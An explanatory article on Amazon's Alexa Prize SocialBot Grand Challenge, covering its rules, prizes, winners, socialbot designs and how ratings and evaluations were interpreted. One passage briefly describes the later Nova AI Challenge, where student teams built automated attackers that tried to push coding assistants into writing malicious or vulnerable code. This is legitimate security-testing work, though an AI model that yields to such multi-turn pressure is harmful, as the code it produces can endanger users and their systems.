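# The Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge

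## The competition's goal, rules, prizes and winners

The Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge was a university competition in conversational artificial intelligence that Amazon ran from 2016 to 2023. Student teams built socialbots, which are programs designed for open-ended conversation rather than tasks such as playing a song. Members of the public talked to them through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The goal was a socialbot that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation on popular topics for 20 minutes. Amazon held five editions, with finals in 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023. It offered a $1 million research grant to the winning team's university if the team's socialbot met the goal, but none did.

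Voice assistants of the mid-2010s handled short exchanges of a request and an answer. In *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the first edition, Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) called sustained and engaging dialogue the next frontier, and argued that research would move faster with large amounts of data and feedback from real users. University groups rarely have either, but Amazon could provide both through its millions of Alexa customers.

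A user reached a socialbot by saying "Alexa, let's chat". A short recorded message said that the bot was a university project still in development and explained how to stop it. Alexa then connected the user to one of the competing bots at random. Every bot opened with the same greeting and did not reveal its team's name, because Amazon did not want a university's reputation to affect the ratings. When the user ended the conversation, Alexa asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and any comments, and Amazon forwarded both to the team.

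Amazon's speech recognition turned the user's words into text and sent the text, but never the audio, to the team's program. The program interpreted the words, kept track of the conversation, chose what to talk about next and composed a text reply, which Amazon's text-to-speech system read aloud. Since all the bots shared the same speech recognition and the same voice, a team could stand out only by what its program replied and how fast.

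### The 20-minute goal

Amazon announced the competition on 26 September 2016. AWS's *First Annual Alexa Prize* (2016), the launch post on the blog of Amazon's cloud-computing arm, described the grand challenge as "conversing coherently and engagingly with humans for 20 minutes". The post set no minimum score, and a single lucky conversation might have seemed enough to meet the challenge.

Later editions set numerical thresholds for the $1 million prize. Under Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for 2023, the university would receive the money if and only if the first-placed team earned a composite score of at least 4.0 out of 5 in the judged final and at least two-thirds of its socialbot's conversations there lasted 20 minutes or more. The same thresholds applied in 2021, according to *Alexa Prize Grand Challenge 4 Awarded to Team from Czech Technical University* (2021), a report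 on the news site Voicebot. When Amazon announced the 2023 results, it worded the second condition a little more strictly, saying the judges had to find that two-thirds of the conversations remained coherent and engaging for at least 20 minutes. Under the rules, that condition concerned only duration, and quality counted only through the score.

Amazon decided against using the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and in which a questioner tries to work out whether an unseen partner is a person or a machine. According to Ram and colleagues, Amazon did not want users to spend the conversation guessing what they were talking to, or trying to expose it with clever questions. Users knew from the start that they were talking to a machine, and Amazon asked them only to have as good a conversation as they could. This also suited a product with paying customers, who had no reason to act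 as examiners. Amazon expected the goal to take several years to reach and planned a multi-year competition.

### From application to final

Teams of full-time students at accredited universities could enter with a faculty adviser. Amazon reported that more than 100 teams from 22 countries applied for the first edition. It selected teams based on the scientific contribution they promised, the technical merit and novelty of their plans, and their apparent ability to carry them out. In 2023 it accepted at most ten teams.

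The 2023 calendar shows roughly how a bot reaches the final. Teams had from mid-November to late January to build a first version, which then had to pass Amazon's certification. For about three weeks, only Amazon employees could talk to it. Amazon could hold a bot back at this stage if it had low ratings, broke down too often or filtered offensive content badly. Public conversations began in March, and the semifinals ran through May and June. Teams could keep changing their programs throughout.

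The two bots with the highest average user rating over the last 14 days of the semifinals advanced to the finals automatically. Amazon could add up to three more at its discretion, based on relevance, coherence, speed, scientific merit and other criteria. It did so in 2023, when there were five finalists according to Technický týdeník, a Czech technical weekly, which also reported that the teams' technical papers had counted alongside user ratings. The first two editions had three finalists each, two chosen by rating and one a wildcard.

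Socialbots had to speak English and could not ask users for personal data. To keep the contest about conversation, Amazon could limit long runs of jokes or quiz questions, which were an easy way to fill 20 minutes. Team members could not rate any socialbot, including their own, or pay others to do so. Each team also had to write a technical article detailed enough for other researchers to replicate the work, without including any of Amazon's user data. The students kept ownership of their socialbots but granted Amazon a permanent, royalty-free licence to whatever they developed for the competition.

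For the judged final, Amazon appointed "interactors", who talked to the finalist bots, and judges, who followed the conversations without knowing which team's bot was speaking. Each judge then scored the conversation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, coherence and interest. The first final took two days in Seattle in November 2017, with professional conversationalists as interactors and five judges.

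The composite score was based on the mean of the judges' ratings. Under the 2023 rules, Amazon could also include the bot's average user rating from the semifinals and the mean rating from an audience, each with the weight of one judge. With five judges and both additions, the user and audience ratings would each have made up a seventh of the score. Duration affected a team's rank only in a tie.

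### Prizes and grants

Amazon paid out money under several headings, and accounts of the competition sometimes run them together.

Amazon gave grants to the selected teams' universities at the start of the competition, regardless of how the teams later performed. In the first edition, it offered up to ten grants of $100,000 and reserved the right to invite more teams without one. By 2021, every participating team's university received $250,000. In 2023, Amazon intended this sum to cover two full-time students throughout the competition and one month of the adviser's salary. Teams also received Alexa devices, free cloud computing and help from Amazon's engineers.

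Students split their team's prize equally, and advisers received nothing. The winners shared $500,000 in each of the first four editions.

The $1 million was a research grant to the winning team's university, separate from the stipends and the students' prize. Amazon would pay it only if the team's socialbot met the grand challenge, but none did. The ten stipends, the first prize and this grant add up to exactly the $2.5 million that Amazon advertised in 2016, so two-fifths of that sum depended on meeting the challenge.

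In 2023 Amazon split the team prizes into two tracks. The overall performance prize still depended on the composite score in the judged final. The new prize for scientific invention and innovation was open to any team that completed the semifinals, including those that missed the final. Teams competing for it submitted two-page summaries of their experiments at the end of the first public phase and again after the semifinals. Amazon graded these and invited the strongest teams to present their work to a panel of scientists, who scored each presentation from 1 to 10. Each track paid prizes of $250,000, $50,000 and $25,000. Amazon thus divided equally between the tracks the same $650,000 total as in earlier years, when the prizes were $500,000, $100,000 and $50,000. Amazon said the science prize was meant to let teams study the fundamentals of open conversation more deeply.

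### Results

Most of the results come from Amazon's own announcements: Amazon for 2017, Amazon (2018) for the second edition, and *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition* for 2021. The 2020 scores come from *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* by Emory NLP, the winning team's laboratory. Scores and durations are averages from the judged final, and a dash marks a figure missing from these announcements.

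| Edition | Teams | First place | Second place | Third place | Winner's score and duration | Team prizes | Hours of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 selected, 15 in semifinals | Sounding Board, University of Washington | Alquist, Czech Technical University | What's Up Bot, Heriot-Watt University | 3.17; 10 min 22 s | $500,000; $100,000; $50,000 | over 40,000 |
| 2018 | 8 | Gunrock, UC Davis | Alquist, Czech Technical University | Alana, Heriot-Watt University | 3.1; 9 min 59 s | $500,000; $100,000; $50,000 | – |
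| 2020 | – | Emora, Emory University | Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.81; – | $500,000 for first place | – |
| 2021 | 9 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University | Proto, University at Buffalo | 3.28; 14 min 14 s | $500,000; $100,000; $50,000 | – |
| 2023, overall | 5 finalists | GauchoChat, UC Santa Barbara | NAM, Stevens Institute of Technology | Alquist, Czech Technical University | – | $250,000; $50,000; $25,000 | – |
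| 2023, science | – | Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University | Athena, UC Santa Cruz | HokieBot, Virginia Tech | – | $250,000; $50,000; $25,000 | – |

Emora came closest to the required score of 4.0, with 3.81. The runners-up that year, Stanford and Czech Technical University, scored 3.17 and 3.14. No other winner with a published score got above 3.28. The panels changed between editions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

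The socialbots fell further short of the target for conversation length. The longest published average is 14 minutes and 45 seconds, by Buffalo's Proto, which finished third in 2021. Alquist won that year because the judges rated its conversations higher, although they were half a minute shorter on average.

Five different universities won the five editions, but a few universities placed repeatedly. Czech Technical University finished in the top three every time. Stanford came second in 2020 and 2021, its first two attempts, and almost entirely rewrote its program between them. According to the team's adviser, Christopher Manning, its conversations in the 2021 final were on average more than twice as long as those of the year before. In 2023 Stanford won the prize in the new science track but did not place in the overall track.

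Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the leading computer science schools in the United States, entered two socialbots in 2017, Magnus and RubyStar, and later one named Tartan. None of them finished in the top three.

The volume of conversation grew quickly. By the end of the 2021 edition, Alexa users had spent more than 900,000 hours talking to socialbots, according to an Amazon figure reported in *Alexa Prize Grand Challenge 4 Awarded to Team from Czech Technical University*.

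### After 2023

Amazon ended its 2017 announcement by inviting applications for the next edition, and did much the same in 2018. Its 2023 announcement did not mention a sixth edition, and no later competition was held under the SocialBot Grand Challenge name, though Amazon does not appear to have declared the series over. Amazon had already widened its university programme in 2021 by adding the TaskBot Challenge, for voice programs that guide a user through a complex task.

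Amazon's later university competition, the Nova AI Challenge, concerns software security. The company's Artificial General Intelligence organisation published the overview paper of the first round, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025). Of the ten university teams, five built AI coding assistants that were meant to stay useful while refusing to produce malicious or vulnerable code, and five built automated attackers that tried to get the assistants to produce such code. The attackers and assistants conversed over many turns, as people and socialbots had in the SocialBot Grand Challenge.

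The defenders all started from the same coding model, which Amazon had built for the competition, and lost marks if their systems refused too much. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025), the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders and Purdue University among the attackers, and each team received $250,000. Czech Technical University's team, AlquistCoder, was runner-up among the defenders. According to the university's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), Carnegie Mellon also reached the final, but it again won no prize.

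For the second round, in 2026, Amazon moved from single pieces of code to whole web applications. The assistants had to modify and extend an application over several turns, and the opposing teams' programs then searched the result for exploitable weaknesses. Fetzer (2026), in *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, listed the ten universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Czech Technical University. Amazon scheduled the final for September 2026 and the winners' announcement for October, but as of early December no report of who had won was easy to find.

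## How the socialbots worked and which changes raised their ratings

Most socialbots processed a user's remark in much the same order, and the teams differed mainly in where they put their effort. The teams' technical papers describe the designs and often report how ratings moved after a change. Only a few teams tested a change by randomly assigning live users to one of two versions of a bot.

### From a remark to a reply

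Suppose a user tells Athena, the UC Santa Cruz bot, "I love the Harry Potter movies but the books are better." *Athena 3.0*, by Fan, Bowden and colleagues, describes each stage of the bot's 2023 version.

Amazon's speech recognition supplies the recognised text, alternative readings and a confidence score for each word. Recognition errors affect every later step. For example, a bot that receives "hairy potter" instead of "Harry Potter" may never find the films. For the first edition, Amazon built a speech model tuned to open conversation, and Ram and colleagues reported that its word error rate fell by nearly a third during the competition.

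Athena then splits the text into clauses, since people often do several things in one turn. Here the first clause expresses a liking and the second makes a comparison. One classifier labels what the user is doing in each clause, such as giving an opinion or asking a question. Another picks the topic, which is difficult here because Athena had separate material for movies, books and Harry Potter. The team trained its 2023 topic classifier on labels from a large language model, and the classifier matched 84% of the model's labels on test data.

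Next the program looks for named things and links them to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, "Harry Potter" could mean the character, the novels or the films. Athena had a list of 2.3 million entities and used Wikipedia page views to estimate which were popular. The program also records what has been mentioned, so it can work out what "them" refers to if the user later says "I've read them all". It saves the user's likes in a profile that lasts from one conversation to the next.

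The dialogue manager uses all this to decide which response generators to run. One might continue a script by asking which book the user likes best. Another might retrieve a fun fact, and a third might follow a link in Wikidata to a related film. A neural generator, a language model that composes text word by word, might write a new reply. Athena had 50 response generators by 2023, and the conversations the team annotated had about five candidate replies per turn.

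Athena's response ranker gives each candidate reply a score between 0 and 1, based on the last four turns and the state of the conversation. Team members judged 37,235 candidate replies by hand to train it. The competition rules barred teams from sending raw user data to paid crowdworkers. Finally, Athena checks the chosen reply for profanity and adds markup for Amazon's synthetic voice.

From 2018 Amazon gave teams much of this machinery in CoBot, a Python toolkit. CoBot runs the language analysis, calls the response generators in parallel and passes their candidates to a ranker, and teams can replace any of these parts. It also handles hosting. According to Amazon's paper on the last edition, *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), an overhaul that year cut the time to deploy a change from 20 minutes to under five. CoBot's earlier example bots were so complicated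 that teams spent a lot of effort understanding them and then built their own from scratch.

### Scripts and fresh content

Magnus, one of Carnegie Mellon's entries in 2017, used finite state machines for subjects such as movies and sports. A finite state machine is a fixed set of situations, or states, with rules for moving between them. In one state the bot asks for a favourite film, and the answer takes it to another state, where it asks why. The designers know in advance what the bot can say, and the conversation follows their plan as long as the user gives the kinds of answers they expected.

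As the Harry Potter remark shows, a state machine built to discuss films needs rules in every state for users who would rather discuss books, users who ask a question back, and so on. Ram and colleagues judged the method useful for small, static modules but found that it scaled poorly when content changed and made it harder to switch context.

Sounding Board, the University of Washington bot that won in 2017, divided dialogue management into layers. A main dialogue manager tracked the whole conversation and handed control to smaller "miniskills", each responsible for one kind of activity. A separate error handler took over when speech recognition had low confidence or the bot had no good reply. In a sample conversation from Fang's thesis (2019), *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, the bot makes small talk for four turns, then discusses Superman for ten, science for six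 and celebrities for five.

The team collected recent material for these discussions from the web and stored it as a graph with links between related items. When the bot ran out of things to say about one item, the dialogue manager could follow a link to another. Sounding Board also asked questions about the user's personality and used the answers to help choose content.

Fang credited the win partly to this combination of fresh content and attention to the user. But the judges in the final assessed the bot as a whole, so the result does not show how much was due to the content, the dialogue manager, or the students' skill in polishing both. Fang also found that socialbots' discussions remained shallow when they drew on ordinary prose, such as a news article, and later developed a way to turn an article into a graph that a bot could discuss over several turns.

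Ram and colleagues at Amazon concluded from the first edition that work on the user's experience took the least effort and brought the highest gains. This work included noticing when users were dissatisfied and finding ways to keep them engaged. Teams that concentrated on the science and gave little thought to the user's experience were not among the top performers.

That conclusion came from comparing the teams' designs with their results. Teams that took care over the user's experience may also have been better organised in other ways, and 15 bots are too few to tell these explanations apart. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured what the same bot would have scored without the extra care.

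### Choosing among many replies

The Montreal team's MILABOT (2017) relied much more on machine learning. It combined many response generators, some of which retrieved existing sentences while others composed new ones, and a ranker selected which response to give. The team trained the ranker on user ratings by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time.

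In MILABOT's reinforcement learning, an action was the choice of one candidate reply. Users gave a single rating at the end of the conversation, after perhaps a dozen such choices. Reinforcement learning lets the ranker weigh a reply's immediate effect against its later effects. For example, a joke may please the user now but leave nothing to say next, while a plain question may lead to ten good turns. Heriot-Watt's Alana also learned from ratings in 2017, but its team combined the trained ranker with a second one built on hand-chosen features.

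Ram and colleagues reported that teams with a strong ranker improved their ratings and held longer conversations. The best evidence for this came six years later, in May 2023, when the Santa Cruz team tested two versions of its socialbot, Athena. Half the users got a version in which the ranker made every decision, and the other half got one that gave priority to a hand-written script once it was under way. After nine days, the version controlled by the ranker had an average rating of 3.52, compared with 3.26 for the other, and its conversations were about three turns longer. Both differences were statistically significant.

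This is an A/B test. Both groups talked to Athena on the same days and were assigned a version at random, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change itself. The team then updated the script-priority version and ran the comparison for two more weeks, and the gap shrank to 3.35 against 3.25. Fan and colleagues nevertheless moved all their main traffic to the free ranker.

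### Talking about the user's life

Emora, Emory University's 2020 winner, talked about the user's life and experiences as well as facts about films or sport. A fact-based bot might reply to the Harry Potter remark with the year the first film came out, while a bot like Emora would be more likely to ask when the user first read the books. In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) described the team's next version as asking more personal questions and using hand-written rules to adapt what followed to the user's demographic details.

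Emora's win made the approach attractive, but a win is weak evidence for any single feature of a bot. Athena's team tested personal questions directly. It had a language model write thousands of them, such as whether the user had ever worked on a piece of art with someone else. For 15 days in the summer of 2023, the team compared the full bot with a version that could not ask the new questions.

| Conversations counted for the full bot | Rating, full bot | Rating, without new questions | Turns, full bot | Turns, without new questions |
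|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.48 | 3.41 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| At least one new question | 3.60 | 3.41 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| At least two | 3.68 | 3.41 | 38.4 | 22.3 |
| At least three | 3.76 | 3.41 | 44.7 | 22.3 |

Only the first row preserves the random split. In that row, the difference in rating could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), and the lengths are nearly identical.

The other rows look impressive because they leave out part of one group. A conversation that ends after five turns has little time for a personal question, so counting only conversations with a question picks out users who were already enjoying themselves. Those users are then compared with everyone in the other group, including those who left early. In the table, conversations with a question averaged 32 turns and the whole group averaged 22, so the ones without a question must have averaged fewer than 22 turns.

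Johnston and colleagues wrote that the test had found an improvement in both ratings and conversation length, but that is true only of the selected conversations. Bowden and Walker had reported the same pattern from two earlier tests. The overall rating was 3.71 with their "would you rather" questions and 3.78 without them, but conversations with at least three such questions averaged 4.38.

Users' answers to the best new questions were nearly 50% longer than their average turn. Other questions worked poorly because Athena asked them without the fact meant to introduce them, which may have reduced any benefit.

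### From scripts to language models

In the early editions, teams wrote dialogue by hand for common topics and used neural generation mostly as a fallback. For the 2020 edition, Amazon began supplying generators based on OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, which it had trained further on earlier socialbot conversations. Some teams used them when nothing else produced a good reply. *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (2023) reports that the socialbot Athena ran them mainly in the background because they were slow and changed the subject too often.

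*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 version of Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which used hand-written dialogue as a framework and controlled neural generation to fill it out, so that both the user and the bot could lead the conversation. That version had an average user rating of 3.58.

For 2023, the team had language models do much of their work before conversations began. *Dialogue Distillery*, by Chi, Kim and colleagues, describes how they used the models to write likely user remarks and suitable replies, grouped similar remarks together, and stored the result as a graph of small pieces of conversation. One piece might contain a question about the user's favourite pizza topping and different responses for different answers. The students could read and correct the whole graph before any user heard it, and fix a bad line later without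 retraining a model.

Too many prepared questions made the bot sound like a questionnaire. The team therefore let a smaller neural model, BlenderBot, take over from the script for one or more turns before the next prepared question. More neural turns made the conversation more comfortable but gave the bot less control over where the conversation went.

Chirpy Cardinal conversations that reached the most general of the automatically written pieces had an average rating of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for those that did not. As with Athena's questions, some of the difference comes from which users got that far. Chirpy Cardinal tried its most specific material first, so users who gave up early were less likely to reach the general material. This probably explains a good deal of the 0.35 gap.

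According to Johnston and colleagues, the 2023 edition produced the first competitive bots with little or no hand-written dialogue. They named GauchoChat, HokieBot and the Stevens Institute of Technology's NAM. The paper *NAM* describes the bot's main architecture as consisting only of neural generators and rankers. While they struggled to build in language models, teams new to the competition started about 0.3 points lower than the newcomers of 2021, but they caught up before the semifinals.

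GauchoChat, the overall winner, from UC Santa Barbara, used Vicuna 13B, an openly available language model with 13 billion parameters, as its main response generator. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues in *GauchoChat*, the main weakness of such models is that they wait for instructions. If a user answers "not sure" three times, the model replies politely each time and the conversation ends.

The team's first fix was to change Vicuna's instructions from turn to turn. Students wrote 20 short prompts, such as "Share a fun fact and ask the user for their opinion" or "Encourage storytelling." A much smaller model selected which prompts to add to Vicuna's standing instructions, based on the conversation so far. After the Harry Potter remark, it might select the prompt to suggest a book or the one to offer a personal opinion, and Vicuna would follow that prompt in its reply.

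To train the small model, the team gave every past conversation a reward. For conversations of at least five turns, the reward was the user rating plus 0.2 for each turn. For shorter ones, it was the rating minus 0.2 times the length of the longest conversation in the data. The team trained a second model to predict this reward for a given reply, then used reinforcement learning to train the small model to choose prompts that led to high predicted rewards.

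The formula favours long conversations. A 20-turn conversation rated 4 scores 8, while a 40-turn conversation rated 2 scores 10. Every reply in a conversation received the same reward, including dull replies in good conversations.

The second remedy was to change the topic when the user lost interest. GauchoChat prompted Vicuna with several differently worded questions about whether the user seemed bored, then combined the answers. If they suggested boredom, GauchoChat chose a new topic, looked for a matching article in its collection and added a summary to the prompt.

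Johnston and colleagues reported that GauchoChat's three-day average rating rose by about 0.5 after the team introduced prompt selection, and by 0.3 to 0.4 after it introduced topic switching. These are large gains, but they come from comparing one period with another. Students changed their bots constantly, and the mix of users varied from week to week, so the rise may have had several causes.

The team introduced prompt selection on 19 March 2023, but Vicuna's developers didn't announce the model until 30 March. The gain may therefore have come from an earlier version of the bot that used a different language model.

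Wang and colleagues' second piece of evidence on topic switching was that switches succeeded 64% of the time in the highest-rated conversations and 37.5% of the time in the lowest-rated. They counted a switch as successful if the user's next turn contained a word such as "yes", "okay" or "sure", but the same paper gives "sure" as an example of a bored reply. A user in a good mood is also more likely both to say yes and to give a high rating.

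Other teams also relied on before-and-after figures. In *Athena* (2020), the Santa Cruz team linked three successive rating increases of 0.1 to better topic transitions, a new introduction and smoother alternation between generators. The last two changes came ten days apart, so it is hard to separate their effects from each other or from ordinary drift in the ratings.

Language models did less well in a live test that split conversations between two versions of Athena. The average rating was 3.29 when the team added unedited replies from several language models to the pool of candidates, against 3.46 without them. With about 300 conversations in each group, this gap could be due to chance if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.1 points or more. Fan and colleagues also found that the models often gave vague replies to incomplete remarks, which were common in speech. GauchoChat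 did well with a comparable model, so much probably depended on how a team controlled it. GauchoChat's students wrote instructions for the model by hand instead of writing dialogue.

### Response delay

Large models made the bots slower, which matters more in speech than in text because a person waiting for a speaker to answer hears only silence, while a person using a text chatbot can watch the words appear. Alexa also gave the bots a hard limit of ten seconds to reply.

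Because of the limit, Carnegie Mellon's 2023 team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna instead of the 13-billion-parameter version it wanted, as it explained in *Tartan*. Even the smaller model sometimes took too long, and the bot discarded any reply that took more than two seconds. GauchoChat's team gave its article search a four-second limit in late May. The bot then told users it had interesting news, but had none to give them when the search exceeded the limit. Its ratings fell until the team moved the search into the background.

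Some teams hid the delay. GauchoChat and the University of Illinois's CharmBana spoke a short first response while the large model worked on the rest. While the bot was talking and the user was thinking, Chirpy Cardinal predicted several things the user might say next and had Falcon 40B, a much larger model than BlenderBot, prepare a reply to each. If the user said something close to one of the predictions, the bot could give the prepared reply at once. Otherwise BlenderBot replied.

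## What user ratings, judges and annotators showed, and what researchers could reuse

### The measures

Teams guided their work mostly by the user rating, the answer to "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Users had different reasons for their ratings, so one might give a bot a 5 for being funny while another found it ignorant. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reported a standard deviation of 1.5 for the 2017 ratings. An even split between 1s and 5s would have given 2.

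Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), who had worked on Heriot-Watt's Alana, found in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* that users had rated fewer than half of the conversations from 2017. They also found some plainly bad conversations with good ratings and some good ones with bad ratings, and no correlation between the ratings and users' comments.

Amazon also tracked the median and 90th-percentile length of conversations. It used the 90th percentile, the length that one in ten conversations exceeded, to estimate how long a bot could keep a willing user talking. But longer conversations were not necessarily better. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) attributes two jumps in the average number of turns in 2017 to games and quizzes that teams had added. Amazon told the teams to remove them.

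To measure the response error rate, trained annotators read a sample of exchanges and marked replies that were irrelevant, incorrect or inappropriate. The rate doesn't depend on individual users' moods, but it is a poor measure of how good the replies were, because a bot that always answered "That's interesting, tell me more" would make few errors.

In the final, judges scored the conversations and also decided when they ended. In 2018, according to Khatri and colleagues, three judges independently decided when a conversation had stopped being coherent and engaging, and it officially ended once two of them had signalled. Duration in the final therefore depended on the judges' patience, whereas public users chose when to leave.

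### Two minutes in public, ten in the final

The 2017 finalists' conversations with the public had a median length of 1 minute 53 seconds. Yet Sounding Board, the winner, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final.

Members of the public could leave at any moment, and some may have tried the feature out of curiosity, disliked the first topic or been interrupted. The people in the final had come to hold a conversation and knew what the bot was supposed to achieve. The figures also summarise different things. A few very long conversations raise an average but hardly change a median, and the public figure covers three bots over six months of development, while the final tested one finished bot.

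These statistical differences probably explain only part of the gap, and most of it seems to have come from having a willing conversation partner. The finalists' median conversation length rose by just 14% during the competition. Ninety percent of their public conversations lasted no more than 8 minutes 8 seconds, and Sounding Board's average in the final was longer than that.

The judges were stricter than the public, however. They gave Sounding Board an average of 3.17, while the three finalists' public rating had reached 3.45. Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to score how engaging conversations were, and they gave an average of 2.4, compared with 3.0 from users in general. A customer can give a 5 after a pleasant two-minute conversation that ends before the bot repeats itself.

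Conversations with the public were still usually short. Stanford's 2020 bot came second in the final, but its median conversation with Alexa users lasted 2 minutes 16 seconds.

### Whether the bots improved

*Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that the average semifinal rating rose from 3.19 in 2018 to 3.47 in 2020. Better bots are one possible reason, but Amazon's speech recognition had also improved, and the users were different people with different expectations.

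To allow for this, Amazon kept old winners running. In 2018 it sent a small share of users to Sounding Board, with updated data. All three 2018 finalists were rated higher than Sounding Board, the best by more than 5%. In 2020 the 2018 winner was the reference, and three of the five finalists were rated higher than it over the semifinals. During a week in June, after the competition had closed to further changes, the finalists averaged between 3.56 and 3.73, and the reference averaged 3.56.

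Progress looks smaller when measured against the reference bot, the 2018 winner. Between the 2018 and 2020 semifinals, the top bot's rating rose by 0.29, from 3.41 to 3.70. But in the June week the best finalist led the reference bot by only 0.17. The reference bot's rating that week was 3.56, higher than any bot's average in the 2018 semifinals. It had gained from its team's later work in 2018, from fresh data and perhaps from better speech recognition.

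Annotators saw even less difference between the old winner and the new finalists:

| Measure in the 2020 semifinals | 2018 winner | Average of the five finalists | Best finalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response error rate | 10.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Replies marked coherent | 64% | 65% | 70% |
| Replies marked engaging | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| Quality of replies, from 1 to 5 | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.96 |

The bot with the highest user rating also had the lowest error rate in the table. The average new finalist was no better than the old winner on quality per reply, but the new bots covered a wider range of topics. Movies made up 37% of the old winner's interactions and between 5% and 20% of each new finalist's.

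The table also shows that the annotators' results depend heavily on what they are asked. They marked about a tenth of the finalists' replies as errors but found about a third of them incoherent. Error rates from different papers are even harder to compare. Ram and colleagues reported a rate between 20.8% and 28.6% in the 2017 semifinals, whereas Khatri and colleagues reported 13.22% for a comparable point that year.

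Conversations grew longer too. The 90th percentile of conversation length for the finalists, measured at the end of the semifinals, rose from just under 10 minutes in 2018 to just over 12 in 2020. The pandemic may have contributed to the increase, since the 2020 semifinals took place in March and April, when many people were at home with time to talk.

Johnston and colleagues reported that the best ratings in 2023 passed those of 2021 around the time of the final, but also that ratings in 2023 were "lower across the board". These statements seem to conflict. The first is based on the highest daily average that any finalist achieved within seven days, while the second appears to concern ratings in general.

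A fall in the number of ratings could raise the best daily score even while the average dropped, because the highest of many daily averages depends partly on luck, and luck has more effect when there are fewer ratings. Five finalists produce 35 daily averages in a week. If all five were equally good and each received 100 ratings a day, spread as widely as those of 2017, the highest of the 35 would typically be about 0.3 points above the bots' true average. With 400 ratings a day, it would be only about 0.15 points above.

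Johnston and colleagues attributed the lower ratings to higher expectations, since the public had by then encountered text chatbots built on large language models. This is plausible, but the new bots were also slow, and teams spent part of the semifinals improving the visuals on devices with screens. Running a 2021 bot alongside the new ones could separate the effect of higher expectations from the effect of changes in the bots.

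### Ranking bots and judging single conversations

In 2017, more than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered to talk to the 15 bots and rate them. They ranked the bots much as the public did, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings, although their ratings were 20% lower on average.

Single conversations were much harder to assess. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the user's rating from the words exchanged, the number of turns, the duration and the bot's response time. Predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.352, so the model explained only about an eighth of the variation in ratings.

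These results are consistent. A bot's average over 2,500 ratings has a standard error of about 0.03 points because differences in taste and luck mostly cancel out, which they can't do in a rating of one conversation. A better model might have predicted more, but two people can also disagree about the same conversation.

Across bots, user ratings had a correlation of −0.88 with response error rate and 0.81 with median conversation duration, but almost none with vocabulary size. Amazon also combined ten measures into one score, giving a bot a point for each measure on which it came close enough to the two bots with the best user ratings. Venkatesh and colleagues called this score's correlation of 0.66 with user ratings strong, but the error rate alone correlated more strongly. The score was also partly based on user ratings, so some agreement was inevitable.

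For 2023, Amazon added a sign test, which compares two bots using only the people who rated both. Suppose a strict user gives bot A a 2 and bot B a 1, while a generous user gives them 5 and 4. Each user counts as one vote for A, regardless of how strictly they rate. When someone rated a bot more than once, the test uses their average rating for it. If the bots were equally good, each would win about half the votes, and with 100 voters, a split of 60 to 40 or wider would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

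The test does not measure how much better a user found one bot than another, and it cannot use people who talked to only one. Users who came back may also differ from the rest. In 2017, people who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave an average rating of 2.8, slightly below the general average of 3.0. Tied ratings may also hide a real preference, because in five user studies Venkatesh and colleagues found that people often gave several bots the same score even though they had a clear order in mind.

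### Errors that users let pass

A rating covers a whole conversation, so it cannot show which reply went wrong. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) looked at individual replies from Stanford's 2020 bot, which they had helped to build. They studied the part that used a GPT-2 language model to chat about everyday matters such as food, family and plans.

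In a random sample of 100 exchanges, 53 of the bot's replies contained an error, such as ignoring the user or asking for something the user had already said. Users expressed dissatisfaction in the next turn in only 8 of those 53 cases, so counting complaints would miss most errors. Some users instead patiently explained things to the bot, such as what it means to clean a room. With a sample this small, the true error rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

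Some problems came from outside the language model. In 22 of the 100 exchanges, the user's remark was unclear, for instance because of background noise or faulty speech recognition. But when See and Manning excluded unclear remarks and users who were already dissatisfied, 46% of the remaining replies still had errors. Users were least tolerant of repetition.

The two researchers then trained a model to predict whether a reply would leave the user dissatisfied. Its predictions barely correlated with the errors the researchers had marked. It relied heavily on whether the user was already unhappy, which is easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning. It was still somewhat useful for choosing between replies to the same remark, where the user's mood is the same for every candidate. In 270 cases, an expert preferred the model's choice 46% of the time and a random alternative 36%.

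In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), Finch, Finch and Choi of Emory University compared ways of finding out what is wrong with a chatbot. One of the four bots they tested was Emory's own Emora. They had 46 students hold 400 text conversations of at least 30 turns with the bots. Paid annotators then scored whole conversations or single replies from 1 to 5, chose the better of two conversations, or answered yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether it contradicted something the bot had said earlier.

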